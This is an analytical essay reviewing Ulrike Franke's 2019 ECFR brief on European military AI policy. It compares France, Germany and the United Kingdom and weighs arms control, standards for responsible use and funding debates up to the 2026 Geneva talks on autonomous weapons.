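# Ulrike Franke's "Not smart enough" (2019) and European thinking on military AI

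## The brief, its author and its account of military AI

*Not smart enough*, by Ulrike Franke, is a policy brief on how European states think about the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank, published it in December 2019 under the subtitle "The poverty of European military thinking on artificial intelligence". Franke's main claim is that Europeans pay the subject too little attention. She calls the problem a "double neglect". European governments avoid talking about military AI, except to discuss limits on "killer robots", and the experts who study it write about the United States, China and to some extent Russia, but not Europe. Her main request is for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), to draft a coordinating strategy for military AI, to which the member states would then respond.

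ECFR was founded in 2007 and had offices in seven European capitals when the brief appeared. The Open Society Foundations and other donors fund it. It takes no collective positions, so the brief presents only Franke's views. She wrote for readers who follow EU defence policy, and she names several EU schemes without explaining them. Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is the framework in which member states run joint defence projects. The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the EU budget line for joint defence research and development. Franke notes that the EU had set aside up to 8 percent of the fund's 2021–2027 budget for disruptive defence technologies and high-risk innovation. "European technological sovereignty" means depending less on other powers for key technologies. It was a declared goal of Ursula von der Leyen's Commission, which took office in the month the brief was published.

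Franke bases her case for urgency on these schemes. She thinks governments that disagree about military AI will struggle to build weapons together. Her chief example is the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter meant to fly with swarms of autonomous drones. France, Germany and Spain were developing it jointly, even though she found France and Germany at opposite ends of the range of European positions on AI.

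### How the brief came about

Franke studied drones before she turned to AI. Her Oxford doctorate was on their use by western armed forces, and she worked on drones in counterterrorism for Ben Emmerson, then a United Nations special rapporteur, according to Panthéon-Sorbonne's profile *Ulrike Franke*. In 2019 she was a policy fellow at ECFR in London. She spent that summer as a Governance of AI fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, where she did part of the research for the brief. She now works from Paris. The profile *Dr Ulrike Franke*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think-tank in London, lists her as a senior associate fellow at RUSI and ECFR. She also teaches at Sciences Po Paris and remains a policy affiliate of GovAI, the research organisation that grew out of the Oxford programme.

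The brief was Franke's third ECFR paper on AI in seven months. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence* (June 2019), she asked how far Europe could become sovereign in AI. She named three inputs that any AI industry needs (talent, data and hardware) and found Europe behind on each. The fourth of her five proposed remedies was to adopt AI in the armed forces "within limits", meaning without lethal autonomous weapons. In support, she cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's argument that few countries can build a fifth-generation fighter or an aircraft carrier, but algorithms are a cheaper field to enter, so middle powers might compete in fields that the largest states have had to themselves. This argument is a little at odds with her finding that Europe was short of data and dependent on American chips. But it gives European states in particular a reason to want military AI, and it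 is a pity that she did not return to it in December.

The July paper, *Machine politics* (Franke and Sartori, 2019), compared the national AI plans of France, Germany and Italy. Paola Sartori worked on it as a researcher at the Istituto Affari Internazionali before moving to the European Defence Agency. She and Franke noticed that many European states seemed to be holding two separate discussions. Governments talked publicly about arms control, while defence companies worked out how to put AI into their products. The paper also supplied much of the technical groundwork for the December brief, in which Franke reused its passages on autonomy, opaque systems and biased data with little change. The brief mainly added a wider survey of military uses and a new comparison of countries, with the United Kingdom in place of Italy.

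In September 2019 Franke chaired a workshop that ECFR held with the London office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats. ECFR's page *Artificial Intelligence and autonomy in warfare* records twenty-two participants from France, Germany and the United Kingdom, including officials, experts and people from industry. One of the three panels was titled "French, British, and German views – Room for (dis)agreement?", which is roughly the question that the brief's second half addresses. The foundation also paid for the brief, and Franke writes that it would not have been possible without that support. The workshop was off the record. For the brief, Franke drew on official documents and reports of industry projects, and also on private conversations and interviews, which readers cannot check.

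### What she means by military AI

Franke begins by noting that AI is hard to define. The usual definition covers machines that do things one would expect to require human intelligence, but people have tended to raise the standard whenever a machine met it. She settles for the working description that humans used to tell computers how to act, and now computers learn how to act. In the brief, "AI" mostly means machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

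She therefore argues that it makes little sense to count or compare AI as if it were a type of weapon. She calls it an "enabler", something that improves other systems, and prefers terms such as "AI-enabled cyber defences". On this view, military AI includes any military use of the technology, from sorting drone footage and predicting repairs to weapons. The breadth matters to her argument because objecting to autonomous weapons does not commit a government to any position on maintenance software.

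Analysts already disagreed about how much AI would change war. Franke cites Frank Hoffman, who thought it might alter even the nature of war, and Kenneth Payne, who saw a change in the psychology of strategy. Andrea Gilli was more cautious, pointing to historical precedents and to factors that would soften the effect. Franke does not choose between these views. She notes only that everyone seems to expect some effect, which is enough for her purpose.

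Franke described the AI of 2019 as "narrow", meaning that each system handled one task, and most of it as "brittle", meaning that it failed when a task differed slightly from its training. "Narrow" no longer describes the field, because general-purpose models now write software, do mathematics and interpret images within a single system. Armed forces still train systems for particular jobs, however. In May 2026, for example, the British Forces Broadcasting Service reported in *Ukrainian drones learn from 4 years of war* that Ukraine had gathered more than 200 years' worth of drone footage and was using the footage for machine learning to make its drones more lethal.

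Franke takes more care over the difference between AI and autonomy, which public debate tends to confuse. She defines AI as a system's ability to determine the best course of action towards its goals, and autonomy as the freedom it has to pursue them. A landmine, which goes off without anyone's decision, has crude autonomy but no AI. A program that marks vehicles in a photograph for a human analyst has AI and almost no autonomy. The two are connected because a more capable machine can handle harder tasks in messier surroundings, so its users can give it more freedom. Her definition of AI is rather narrow for her purposes. Image analysis is the first use she describes at length, yet labelling a photograph is hardly choosing a course of action. The looser working sense, machine learning, fits her examples better.

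Franke gave several reasons why an army might want autonomy. Machines can analyse data and react faster than people, which matters most in defence against rockets and missiles. Autonomy also helps with stealth, because a drone that flies itself can do without the radio link that can reveal a remote-controlled one. Autonomous systems may also reduce costs, human error and the strain on soldiers. In July Franke and Sartori had also listed precision, on the hope that machines free of emotion in battle might kill fewer civilians, but Franke left that out in December. She insisted that autonomy has uses other than killing, since a commander can let a vehicle make its own decisions in some areas and still keep it out of targeting.

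Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and engage targets without human intervention. In *Flash Wars*, an earlier ECFR article, Franke cited the Patriot air defence system as a weapon that already fits this description at least in part. In 2019 such weapons were rare and had only specific missions. States had been discussing them at the United Nations since 2013, and campaigners wanted a ban before more capable ones appeared. Franke calls this work laudable but complains that it had crowded out everything else, so that a newspaper reader might well think military AI consisted of killer robots.

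### Eight kinds of use

To correct that impression, she lists eight applications: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; logistics; cyber operations; command and control; semi-autonomous and autonomous vehicles and weapons; swarming; forecasting; and training. She covers them unevenly. She gives command and control one line, on how AI can merge data from many sensors into a single picture, names forecasting without discussing it, and mentions war games and simulations under training.

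The brief's most detailed example is surveillance. American drones had collected hundreds of thousands of hours of video, far more than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon brought in Google and other firms for Project Maven, which used machine learning to search the footage for hostile activity. Software can also compare two photographs of the same ground to find changes, such as a bomb buried since the first was taken. In her June paper, Franke had reported that Google gave up the Maven work in 2018 after its employees protested. She expected European armed forces to meet more resistance of this kind from companies and researchers, because Europeans worry more about military uses of technology.

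Her example in logistics is predictive maintenance, in which sensors monitor an aircraft's parts and software estimates when each will need replacing. Better planning can also get supplies to the right place in the right quantity. Neither use is specific to the military.

Many experts expected AI to bring some of the largest changes in cyber operations. AI can speed up the search for software weaknesses, which helps both defenders trying to patch them and attackers trying to exploit them. Franke foresaw autonomous attacks and cyber weapons that copy themselves. In ECFR's *Europe needs a plan for AI in the military realm*, a short newspaper version of her argument, she explained that such developments could arrive comparatively quickly because cyberspace imposes few physical limits and armed forces need to reorganise less to use AI there than elsewhere.

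Most of these uses make an existing activity faster or cheaper. Franke sees some value in that, especially for armed forces short of money, but she reserves the word "ground-breaking" for technology that lets a force do something it could not do before. Her clearest examples are autonomous vehicles and swarms.

A swarm is a large number of drones, boats or ground vehicles that act independently but in coordination. AI helps with the complex task of coordinating them. Franke, drawing on the political scientist Paul Scharre, explains the military appeal of swarms in terms of mass. Commanders normally limit how many units move at once, because units that lose track of one another may fire on their own side. The enemy can also outflank or pin down a massed formation. A swarm would avoid both problems, because all its members could move at the same time, scatter when attacked and regroup for another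 strike. Large numbers of cheap machines would then be useful against a few expensive ones, and a force could attempt tactics such as a flying minefield or automated waves of attack.

If this reasoning is right, swarms offer more than savings, but in 2019 the support for it was mostly conceptual. Franke could point to military trials and to wide interest among armed forces and arms firms. She also mentioned the drone displays that replace fireworks, but those drones usually fly a route choreographed beforehand, whereas a military swarm would have to coordinate itself in combat. In the newspaper version, she thought there was a good chance that her list missed the most important changes AI would bring to war.

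### The dangers

The brief's section on risks covers the ethical and legal case against letting machines kill, which applies chiefly to LAWS, and technical dangers, which also affect systems that neither kill nor act on their own.

The first of these is opacity. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so engineers have no list of instructions to read, and Franke holds that no human can fully follow its reasoning. This makes mistakes harder to foresee and to spot than in a conventional program. A wrong forecast about an engine part and a wrong identification of a target can both happen this way, though their consequences are very different.

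Biased data is one source of such mistakes. Franke gives two civilian examples, facial recognition software that wrongly matched a disproportionate number of dark-skinned people to criminals and recruitment software that discriminated against women. She extends these to weapons by analogy and offers no military case. The analogy is fair, since the fault lies in how the software is trained, not in how it is used. In war, unlike in recruitment, there is also an opponent with a motive to look for the flaw. An enemy who discovers what a system misreads can deliberately expose the system to it. Franke counts this as a form of sabotage that commanders would have trouble detecting, because they are not used to weapons with such weaknesses.

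Her political worries are about speed. If AI-enabled weapons act fast enough, the first state to use them may gain a large advantage, and others may feel they have to follow, which would result in an arms race. Franke does not discuss how this bears on her own appeal, although a Europe that takes up military AI for fear of falling behind is responding to the pressure she describes. The limits on LAWS that she wants from the Commission would partly address this problem, but they would do little about a race in cyber weapons or surveillance.

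She also warns of "flash wars", a term derived from the "flash crash" on stock markets. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, draws the comparison, describing trading algorithms so fast that microseconds are worth millions of dollars, and crashes that sent markets tumbling within minutes (CNAS 2018). With weapons in place of trading programs, one side's system could react to something unexpected, the other side's system could react to that, and the exchange could escalate before anyone in authority understood how it began. Franke thought the danger greatest in cyber operations, where physical distance and the movement of forces do little to slow things down. The comparison with markets may even understate the danger, because a stock exchange can suspend trading when prices collapse, but no higher authority can halt the fighting between two states.

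## What the brief found in France, Germany and the United Kingdom

Franke argues that both governments and researchers neglect military AI in Europe. She writes that many national AI strategies leave out military uses and that officials seem uncomfortable with the subject. She suspects that researchers pass over Europe because most of them consider it unimportant in this field. As a result, outsiders know little about how European armed forces plan to use AI, although European companies are already building AI-enabled systems.

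Franke makes three complaints that are easy to confuse. She calls European thinking poor in the title, says in the introduction that Europeans pay too little attention, and infers a shortage of information from the double neglect. Most of her evidence is published documents, but a lack of documents is weak evidence for a lack of thought, because a defence ministry can think hard about a weapon and publish nothing. The interviews and reports of industry projects fill only a little of this gap.

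The European Commission had asked member states to have national AI strategies or programmes in place by mid-2019, and Franke counted at least eight that had published one. She examined France, Germany and the United Kingdom, Europe's "big three".

### France

France published the 154-page report *For Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* in March 2018. A team of specialists, including an engineer from the defence procurement agency, wrote it under Cédric Villani, a mathematician who sat in parliament for President Macron's party. They made defence and security one of four priority sectors for industrial policy. They were enthusiastic about AI but warned that France and its neighbours could become "cybercolonies" of the United States and China. In early 2018 the defence ministry announced it would invest €100 million a year in AI research.

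The ministry followed this in September 2019 with a 34-page strategy for military AI, the first that any European state had published. The strategy ranked the United States and China as AI "superpowers" and placed France in a "second circle" with Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It called Europe as a whole an intermediate power in the making. It warned several times about depending on other countries, and especially on their private companies. It also gave examples of military uses and announced several new bodies to help the armed forces adopt AI.

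France is the strongest of Franke's three cases, because the documents are public and the ministry had backed them with money. They show what France intended, but the French projects on her list were still in development. These included ARTEMIS, a platform that lets the procurement agency process very large amounts of data, and nEUROn, an unmanned combat aircraft that Dassault was building with partners from five other countries.

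### Germany

Germany's national strategy, published in November 2018, runs to 47 pages. The ministries for research, the economy and labour led the work and focused mainly on keeping German industry competitive, especially its small and medium-sized firms. Franke finds only one sentence on security and defence, which assigns the matter to the defence ministry.

That count is slightly too low. The passage she quotes has two sentences, one about detecting manipulated content and one that leaves military research to the departments responsible for it, and there is more elsewhere in the document. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Bundeswehr* (2019) is a set of parliamentary questions with the government's answers. In it, deputies of the opposition party AfD cite a page on which the government calls AI important for the future of the Bundeswehr, the German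 armed forces, and promises to protect the population from AI-based attacks. Like Franke, the deputies thought this was far too little.

Franke considers an innocent explanation, that the defence and foreign ministries were consulted on the strategy but did not lead it. She rejects it because the rest of the German debate looked much the same. The Foreign Ministry held an international conference on controlling autonomous weapons in March 2019. The think-tank Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik had set up a panel on how to regulate them. A report for NATO's parliamentary assembly found the alliance's leading scientific powers investing substantially in defence AI, "with the possible exception of Germany".

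She then writes that no report or study had engaged with the idea that AI could give the Bundeswehr new capabilities. This may be right if she meant think-tanks, but it is wrong as a statement about Germany. In June 2019 answers printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, officials listed a Bundeswehr planning office study of what AI and nanotechnology could do for robotics and a project on using AI to aid decisions in military operations. Kommando Heer, the army's command, had described automation and growing autonomy as a megatrend in *Digitalisierung von Landoperationen* (2018). Franke herself describes the clearest counter-example on the same page.

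In October 2019, "to everyone's surprise", as Franke puts it, the German army's office for developing new concepts published a position paper on AI. The office's head, Major General Reinhard Wolski, presented the paper as the basis for using AI in the land forces and wanted concrete projects soon (Amt für Heeresentwicklung 2019). The office proposed improving existing systems (for instance, with image recognition in reconnaissance), developing new weapons, managing personnel and equipment better, and using AI in training.

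The paper opens with a story in which a battalion guarding a transformer station comes under drone attack, and a company arrives to help with four platoons of 5,000 small drones each. Some of the drones carry cameras, some jam the enemy's drones or relay messages, and others carry tiny munitions to attack sensors. The office then describes what it expects of a "hyperwar", in which commanders have seconds to decide. In the English edition, the office calls itself the German Army Concepts and Capabilities Development Centre and argues that people could no longer assign individual targets in the most intense phases of such a fight. A commander would instead release a set of weapons for a particular area and period, and AI would match weapons to targets.

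A few pages later the paper states that humans must always keep authority over decisions of life and death, and it rejects LAWS as undesirable even on military grounds. It reconciles the two positions largely by definition. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is meant primarily to use lethal force against people only, and that learns and acts without human control. This excludes weapons aimed mainly at tanks, aircraft or ships, and any weapon that an operator can override. A machine that hunted tanks by itself would not count, even though tanks have crews. This passage, which Franke does not discuss, suggests that parts of the German army were much closer to French thinking than her contrast between the two countries implies.

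It is unclear how far the army spoke for Germany. One of the paper's authors told Franke privately that the defence ministry (BMVg) was not particularly pleased that it was published. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is consistent with a notice in the English edition that the paper does not reflect the ministry's position. Franke also notes that the French strategy announced new bodies, whereas the German army could only suggest them. She doubted that the ministry would publish its own strategy because it rarely released doctrine, but it has since issued an AI concept.

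The ministry was already writing a document when she made that prediction. The government told parliament in June 2019 that the document would guide how the ministry and the forces under it developed AI capabilities. It named research projects on battlefield reconnaissance and geographical data, but said that it did not normally commission projects purely on AI and had no separate budget line for AI. There is therefore no German figure to compare with France's €100 million. The government also classified its answer about where the Bundeswehr might use deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent advances.

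In the brief's opening summary, Franke writes that Germany sees AI "only as an economic and societal issue". This fairly describes the emphasis of the national strategy, but it is wrong as a description of German policy. Her own evidence includes government conferences on autonomous weapons, which show that Germany saw AI as a security issue too. Her conclusion is more careful, describing arms control as the one setting in which Germans seemed to find military AI acceptable, but even that is too narrow. Germany was helping to develop FCAS and its drone swarms, and in answers printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government said that its opposition to LAWS did not rule out research on AI for weapons with autonomous functions.

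### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom had many documents on AI but no overall plan. Franke pieces together the national position from an industrial agreement on AI, published in April 2018, and a 183-page report by a House of Lords committee. Both are mainly about business, health and ethics, and contain little on geopolitics. The only military application they mention is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

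The committee objected to the government's definition of an autonomous weapon, which required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any conceivable weapon could do that, so Britain could build weapons that other states would call autonomous and still say it had none. The committee asked the government to adopt a definition closer to the one used elsewhere, and the government refused. Franke calls the British definition too broad, but by her own explanation it is too narrow. The German army office's definition has a similar effect by different means, and she might have used this to complicate her picture of three distinct national positions.

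The British defence ministry was doing a lot of work on AI. *Global Strategic Trends*, published in October 2018, put AI first among sixteen strategic challenges and warned that failing to understand it could give competitors advantages. The ministry's in-house think-tank wrote a concept note on how people and machines could work as teams. Its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, opened an AI Lab in 2018, and an Autonomy Programme funded work on algorithms and the next generation of autonomous military systems. Some of these projects became known through a freedom of information request filed in late 2018. Franke attributes the lack of public debate partly to changes of government and to Brexit.

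British industry's most advanced project was Taranis, an armed drone from BAE Systems that located and identified targets by itself in trials. Its development appeared to have stalled after tests between 2013 and 2015. BAE was also working with Italy on Tempest, a fighter planned for 2035 that would reportedly include many AI-enabled technologies. Franke places Britain between the other two countries, less outspoken than France but clearly interested in what AI could do for its forces. Britain is the clearest example of a country that was thinking about military AI despite having little strategy for it.

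### The opinion polls

Franke uses polls to suggest that the French and German strategies match public attitudes. The polling firm IFOP found that 73 percent of French respondents had a positive or very positive view of AI. In a German poll, 69 percent expected AI to destroy a "massive number of jobs", and 74 percent worried that the human element would be lost when machines decide.

These figures do not support a comparison between the countries. The French were asked for their general opinion of AI and the Germans about particular fears, and one person could easily like AI on the whole while expecting it to eliminate jobs. Franke cites no British poll. None of the reported questions concerned the armed forces, so the results do not show whether either public would accept an AI-enabled weapon. At most they show that many Germans were anxious about work and automated decisions, which is consistent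 with the defensive tone Franke finds in the German strategy. This is weak support for her suggestion that some of the national differences have deep philosophical or cultural roots and are likely to last.

### Scarce thinking or scarce publication?

*Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues, allows a partial check on the wider claim. Published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in November 2020, it reported that three EU member states had national strategies on military AI and that only France had published its strategy. The count came from the European Defence Agency (EDA), through which EU defence ministries plan and develop capabilities together. It no longer included the United Kingdom, which had left the EU in January 2020.

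The low count, three out of twenty-seven, supports Franke, but two of the three strategies were not visible to anyone working from public documents, as she did. Boulanin and colleagues write that the European Defence Agency (EDA) had also reportedly been developing a joint view of AI capabilities since 2016, including a common definition, a list of promising applications and a plan for working together, but had published none of these documents. The EDA gave some details in its magazine, *European Defence Matters* (2020). In February 2019 the agency's board had approved a blueprint for coordinating AI work, and that December, the month Franke's brief appeared, staff finished the definition, a glossary and a classification of AI technologies.

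Some of the discussion was public, however, and Franke covers it only briefly. In May 2019 Finland, Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands wrote an informal joint "food for thought" paper on digitalisation and AI in defence. They asked member states to consider what AI would mean for European defence, listed questions for each to answer, and wanted ethics to be central. A brief from the EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, summarises their argument as a warning that forces unable to exploit data and AI would struggle against opponents who could. General Timo Kivinen, Finland's chief of defence, explained in *Finland promotes an EU defence cooperation* that the five had written the paper to stimulate discussion during Finland's presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2019.

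Franke credits the Finnish presidency with getting the EU to deal with the subject "a little", but she does not mention the paper. The omission is awkward because France and Germany, which she presents as opposites, had both signed it. The paper shows that Germany was willing to discuss military AI with its partners outside arms control. But it is a list of questions, so it does not show that the two governments agreed on the answers or wanted the same weapons.

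Later meetings suggest that officials were not too uncomfortable to discuss military AI. About seventy officials, academics and people from industry attended a conference in Brussels in June 2019. According to the EUISS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), participants complained, much as Franke did, that the "killer robots" label hid the uses already in service. AI was also on the agenda for EU defence ministers' August meeting, according to *EU defence ministers to discuss the future of defence cooperation in Helsinki* (2019), an announcement by Finland's Presidency of the Council of the EU.

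Yet the people closest to this work thought it had made little progress. The EUISS's *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that participants from the EU, NATO and national governments at another conference, in November 2019, acknowledged that both organisations were "just beginning to grapple" with AI in defence. They regarded the five-country paper as a first step. An EU expert at SIPRI's workshop in 2020 described member states' work on military AI as limited. Panagiotis Kikiras, who headed the European Defence Agency's technology and innovation unit, told the agency's magazine that defence planners at all levels knew too little about AI and were mostly trying to improve the systems they already had. He added that cooperation became harder once the discussion moved from technical projects to strategy.

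This testimony is better evidence for Franke's title than most of what she collected herself, since it comes from people who could see the unpublished work. It points to a more specific complaint than hers, that European officers and engineers were thinking about particular uses of AI, often in private, but few governments had worked out what they wanted from it overall. The German army office, the Amt für Heeresentwicklung, continued to think about particular uses after the brief. In September 2020 it presented a three-stage path from weapons with smaller crews, through remote-controlled vehicles, to automated ones in *Entwicklung und Einsatz Automatisierter Systeme*, a set of slides now on a freedom-of-information website.

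The claim about researchers is harder to test, because Franke offers only her impression of the field, not a count of publications. There were exceptions, such as Fiott and Lindstrom's *Artificial Intelligence*, which examined what the technology implied for EU security and defence. Finabel, an organisation through which European armies work on interoperability, addressed ground forces in *AI Opportunities and Conditions for EU Land Forces* (2019). In Germany, the defence and security group of the Fraunhofer research institutes, Fraunhofer VVS (2020), soon argued for rules to control the risks of AI in weapons while securing its benefits. But the EUISS, which published Fiott and Lindstrom's paper, belongs to the EU, and Finabel belongs to the armies. Their papers are better evidence that officials addressed the subject than that independent scholars wrote about Europe, so Franke's impression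 of academic writing may well be right.

### What three countries leave out

Choosing the three largest states made sense for a short brief, but Franke could not show that France and Germany stood at opposite ends of a European range without examining the other states. Her claim that military uses were missing from "many" national strategies is also weakly supported, because she names five other published strategies but does not go through them. Kikiras said a study for the EDA found that few states had a separate AI strategy for defence, but that most made some general reference to defence in their national ones. Those references may have been as slight as Germany's, but they still mean that most national strategies did not leave defence out entirely.

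The sample also misses some of the governments that were most active in 2019. Finland, Estonia and the Netherlands helped to write the joint paper, but none has a section in the brief. Sweden is also missing, although the chief strategy officer of Saab, a Swedish arms company, told the EDA's magazine that the company had taken its first steps in AI more than 25 years earlier. The most surprising absence is Spain, the third partner in FCAS. Franke does not say what its government thought about military AI. The United Kingdom has a full section, although it left the EU within weeks of publication and so would not have been among the member states that Franke wanted the Commission to consult.

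## Franke's proposal, the alternatives and the brief's reception

Franke warned that European states that disagree about military AI may clash over the design of the weapons they plan to develop together, since these will contain a good deal of AI. The EU had put much effort into PESCO and the EDF, which depend on partners working together. If France pushed for more AI in FCAS, perhaps even as far as LAWS, and Germany did not, she thought the project "could soon run into problems". She acknowledged that the difficulty might resolve itself, since it was still early enough for national positions to converge.

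The argument is plausible, but Franke does not explain how a difference in attitude would stall a project. Partners in a joint fighter need to agree on a specification, not on AI in general, and they might settle for a common aircraft whose software each air force configures under its own rules. That would be harder for a shared swarm, whose members have to coordinate with one another. Franke also cites no earlier project in her conclusion that broke down this way. She observes that defence companies in all three countries were developing AI-enabled systems whatever their governments thought. This could make the danger worse, because a government that has avoided the subject may discover its objections only after its companies have spent years on a design.

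The coordinating strategy Franke asks for copies what the EU had already done for civilian AI, with "ethical AI" as the guiding principle. The Commission would first name areas where joint work would be particularly useful and set red lines, for instance on developing and using LAWS. Member states would then reply with their own ideas. This procedure is attractive because a government that receives a draft has to respond, even if only to object.

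Her one example of joint work is sharing systems to train algorithms. This is a sensible choice because armies could share training systems without first agreeing on how much freedom to give a weapon. But the proposal takes up only one paragraph, and the example gives little idea of what else the strategy would contain. Part of the red line already existed. Boulanin and colleagues report that the European Parliament called in 2018 for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. In 2019 its members made their approval of the EDF's budget conditional on none of the money funding research on such weapons. This restricted EU spending, but a member state could still develop the weapons at its own expense.

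The Commission was also a doubtful choice of author. Federico Santopinto notes in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, published by the French think-tank IRIS, that the EU formally has no competence in military AI. Lingevicius (2023), in *Military artificial intelligence as power*, found that the Commission had kept the military out of its emerging AI policy even while other EU initiatives supported defence uses. Franke could answer that a document inviting replies needs little legal power, and that the Commission was about to run a large fund for defence research. Still, she was asking the Commission to lead on a subject it had so far chosen to avoid.

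### Arms control first

Many of those who had shaped the public debate wanted governments to settle the limits on autonomous weapons before the weapons spread. They included the campaigners, Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik's International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, and the German Foreign Ministry, which held further meetings after its conference. The timing makes sense, since governments will probably find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies rely on it.

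The ethical case against letting machines kill, as Franke reports it, is that they cannot appreciate the value of a human life or the significance of its loss, so allowing them to kill violates the principles of humanity. The political scientist Frank Sauer argues that a society that uses such machines risks giving up its most basic values if it no longer troubles its "collective human conscience" with killing in war. Better engineering would not answer this objection, because even a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would kill without anyone having weighed the particular death. The legal case depends more on the state of the technology. Lawyers dispute whether an algorithm could distinguish civilians from combatants, judge whether an attack's harm is proportionate and weigh military necessity, but a good enough system might in principle do all three.

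Franke does not reject any of this. She complains that the campaign crowded out discussion of other uses of military AI, and Boulanin and colleagues give a good reason to care about those uses. They point out that biased surveillance software could lead a commander to choose the wrong kind of target, or to concentrate too heavily on one kind. This could happen even if a human made every decision, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it. But Franke does not show that the campaign caused the silence about other uses. German officials who were uneasy about military AI might have said just as little about surveillance software without the campaign.

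Franke and the arms controllers therefore differ mainly in emphasis, although they could disagree about what to do first. She would put limits and joint development in the same document. Someone who thinks the limits must come first has reason to delay joint development until governments have agreed on them.

A treaty would have meant a long wait. In 2019 a UN expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not agree to start drafting an international instrument until 21 November 2026, when they met in Geneva and gave themselves two years to finish it. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, most states favoured a legally binding agreement,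 but the United States and Russia were reluctant to be constrained. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should spell out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

The mandate is weak. Magnus Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Three days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), had urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the result "watered-down", and Jamey Keaten of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), wrote that efforts to establish rules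 had "run aground". That is perhaps too harsh, since the parties now have a period in which to write a text, though any one of them can still block it.

The Geneva outcome strengthens one part of Franke's proposal, because a European red line would not need Russian or American consent. Boulanin and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that aligning 27 governments would be hard but more manageable than aligning the 125 states then party to the convention. However, a European limit would restrain only Europeans, whereas a treaty could also restrain the countries they might have to fight.

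### Standards for responsible use

Boulanin and colleagues wanted common European principles for all military AI, including logistics, planning and recruitment. The German Foreign Office paid for their report as part of its work on rethinking arms control. Within a year of Franke's brief, the ministry she associated with autonomous weapons was therefore funding research on a much wider range of uses. Boulanin and colleagues argued that the EU would gain influence abroad by having its own position. Otherwise, the United States and China, each anxious about the other, might adopt practices that Europeans consider unethical, and the EU might come under pressure to reconsider its demand for human control.

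They propose separate expert discussions on law, ethics and safety. The legal proposal is the most concrete. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful, but only 11 of the 27 EU members appeared to have a formal procedure for this, and only five had published detailed information about it. AI makes these checks harder because engineers can easily modify software after an army has bought it, and it is unclear which changes should trigger another review. If a system keeps changing after activation, its review could be out of date as soon as soldiers use it. Governments with experience of these problems could help those that had no procedure.

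On ethics, member states already agreed that humans should stay in control, but not on what this required. Germany said that a weapon's algorithms should never risk overriding a human command to deactivate it. The Netherlands insisted on "meaningful human control", while Estonia thought the control needed would depend on the weapon and the surroundings. In 2020, France, Germany and Finland argued for limits on the time and space in which such weapons could operate. France and Germany were therefore closer on this question than Franke suggests by placing them at opposite ends of the spectrum, though they may still have wanted different amounts of AI in a fighter.

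To make military AI safer, Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the European Defence Fund pay for research into testing it and making its decisions easier to explain. They also want research on methods for pooling data across the EU, which is close to Franke's idea of sharing training systems.

The two proposals conflict mainly over who should lead. Boulanin and colleagues want the EDA to convene national experts to work out how the EU's civilian guidelines apply to armed forces. Working groups of the Council, where governments meet, would discuss law and arms control, and the Commission would mainly fund research. Boulanin and colleagues would also ask governments to publish their military AI strategies, or at least summaries. This fits the EU's limited powers better than Franke's plan, but it spreads the work over so many bodies that none would have to produce an overall answer. Standards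 of conduct also don't determine what to build. A government could comply with all of them without knowing what it wanted AI for, which was a large part of Franke's complaint.

### Money, scale and the American alliance

In a 2020 brief for the EUISS, the defence technology analyst Simona Soare compared Europe with the United States and argued that European forces had to modernise fast enough to keep fighting alongside American ones. If only a few NATO members could afford advanced AI, the others would depend on them for operations and even for the information behind collective decisions. She expected European states to feel pressure to imitate American systems or buy them.

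Soare cited an estimate that closing the digital gap would cost $30–50 billion a year for a decade, more than all EU members together spent on defence research and development. Seven of the 27 countries did 90 percent of Europe's research and development on defence AI. American AI programmes ran for under two years, while the few PESCO projects on AI had no delivery deadline. Soare returned to the problem in *European Defence and AI* (2021), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Joint European spending on defence research and technology had fallen in 2019 to about 31 percent of its 2007 level, the lowest on record, even though spending on equipment was rising. She concluded that Europeans were more willing to buy technology off the shelf than to develop it together.

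Some of these figures cover more than military AI. The $30–50 billion comes from a 2017 Munich Security Conference report and covers digital modernisation in general, and the 31 percent covers joint research on every kind of defence technology. Soare warns that the short American timetables are misleading, because they describe prototypes and limited deployments. She quotes a RAND study that expected investments in AI for operations to yield products only after five to fifteen years. The concentration of research in seven countries matters most for Franke's plan, because if the Commission asked every member state for its views, twenty of the replies would come from countries that together did a tenth of the research.

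Soare writes that the EDF will produce results only if Europeans share a vision of what AI is for in defence, a view close to Franke's. But their priorities could conflict. Franke bases her request on European technological sovereignty, while Soare wants forces that can work with American ones. Buying American software might serve Soare's aim but undermine Franke's. Red lines in a strategy from Brussels would not govern the AI that American forces use from bases in Europe either, so Soare wanted Europeans to help write the rules for its operational use.

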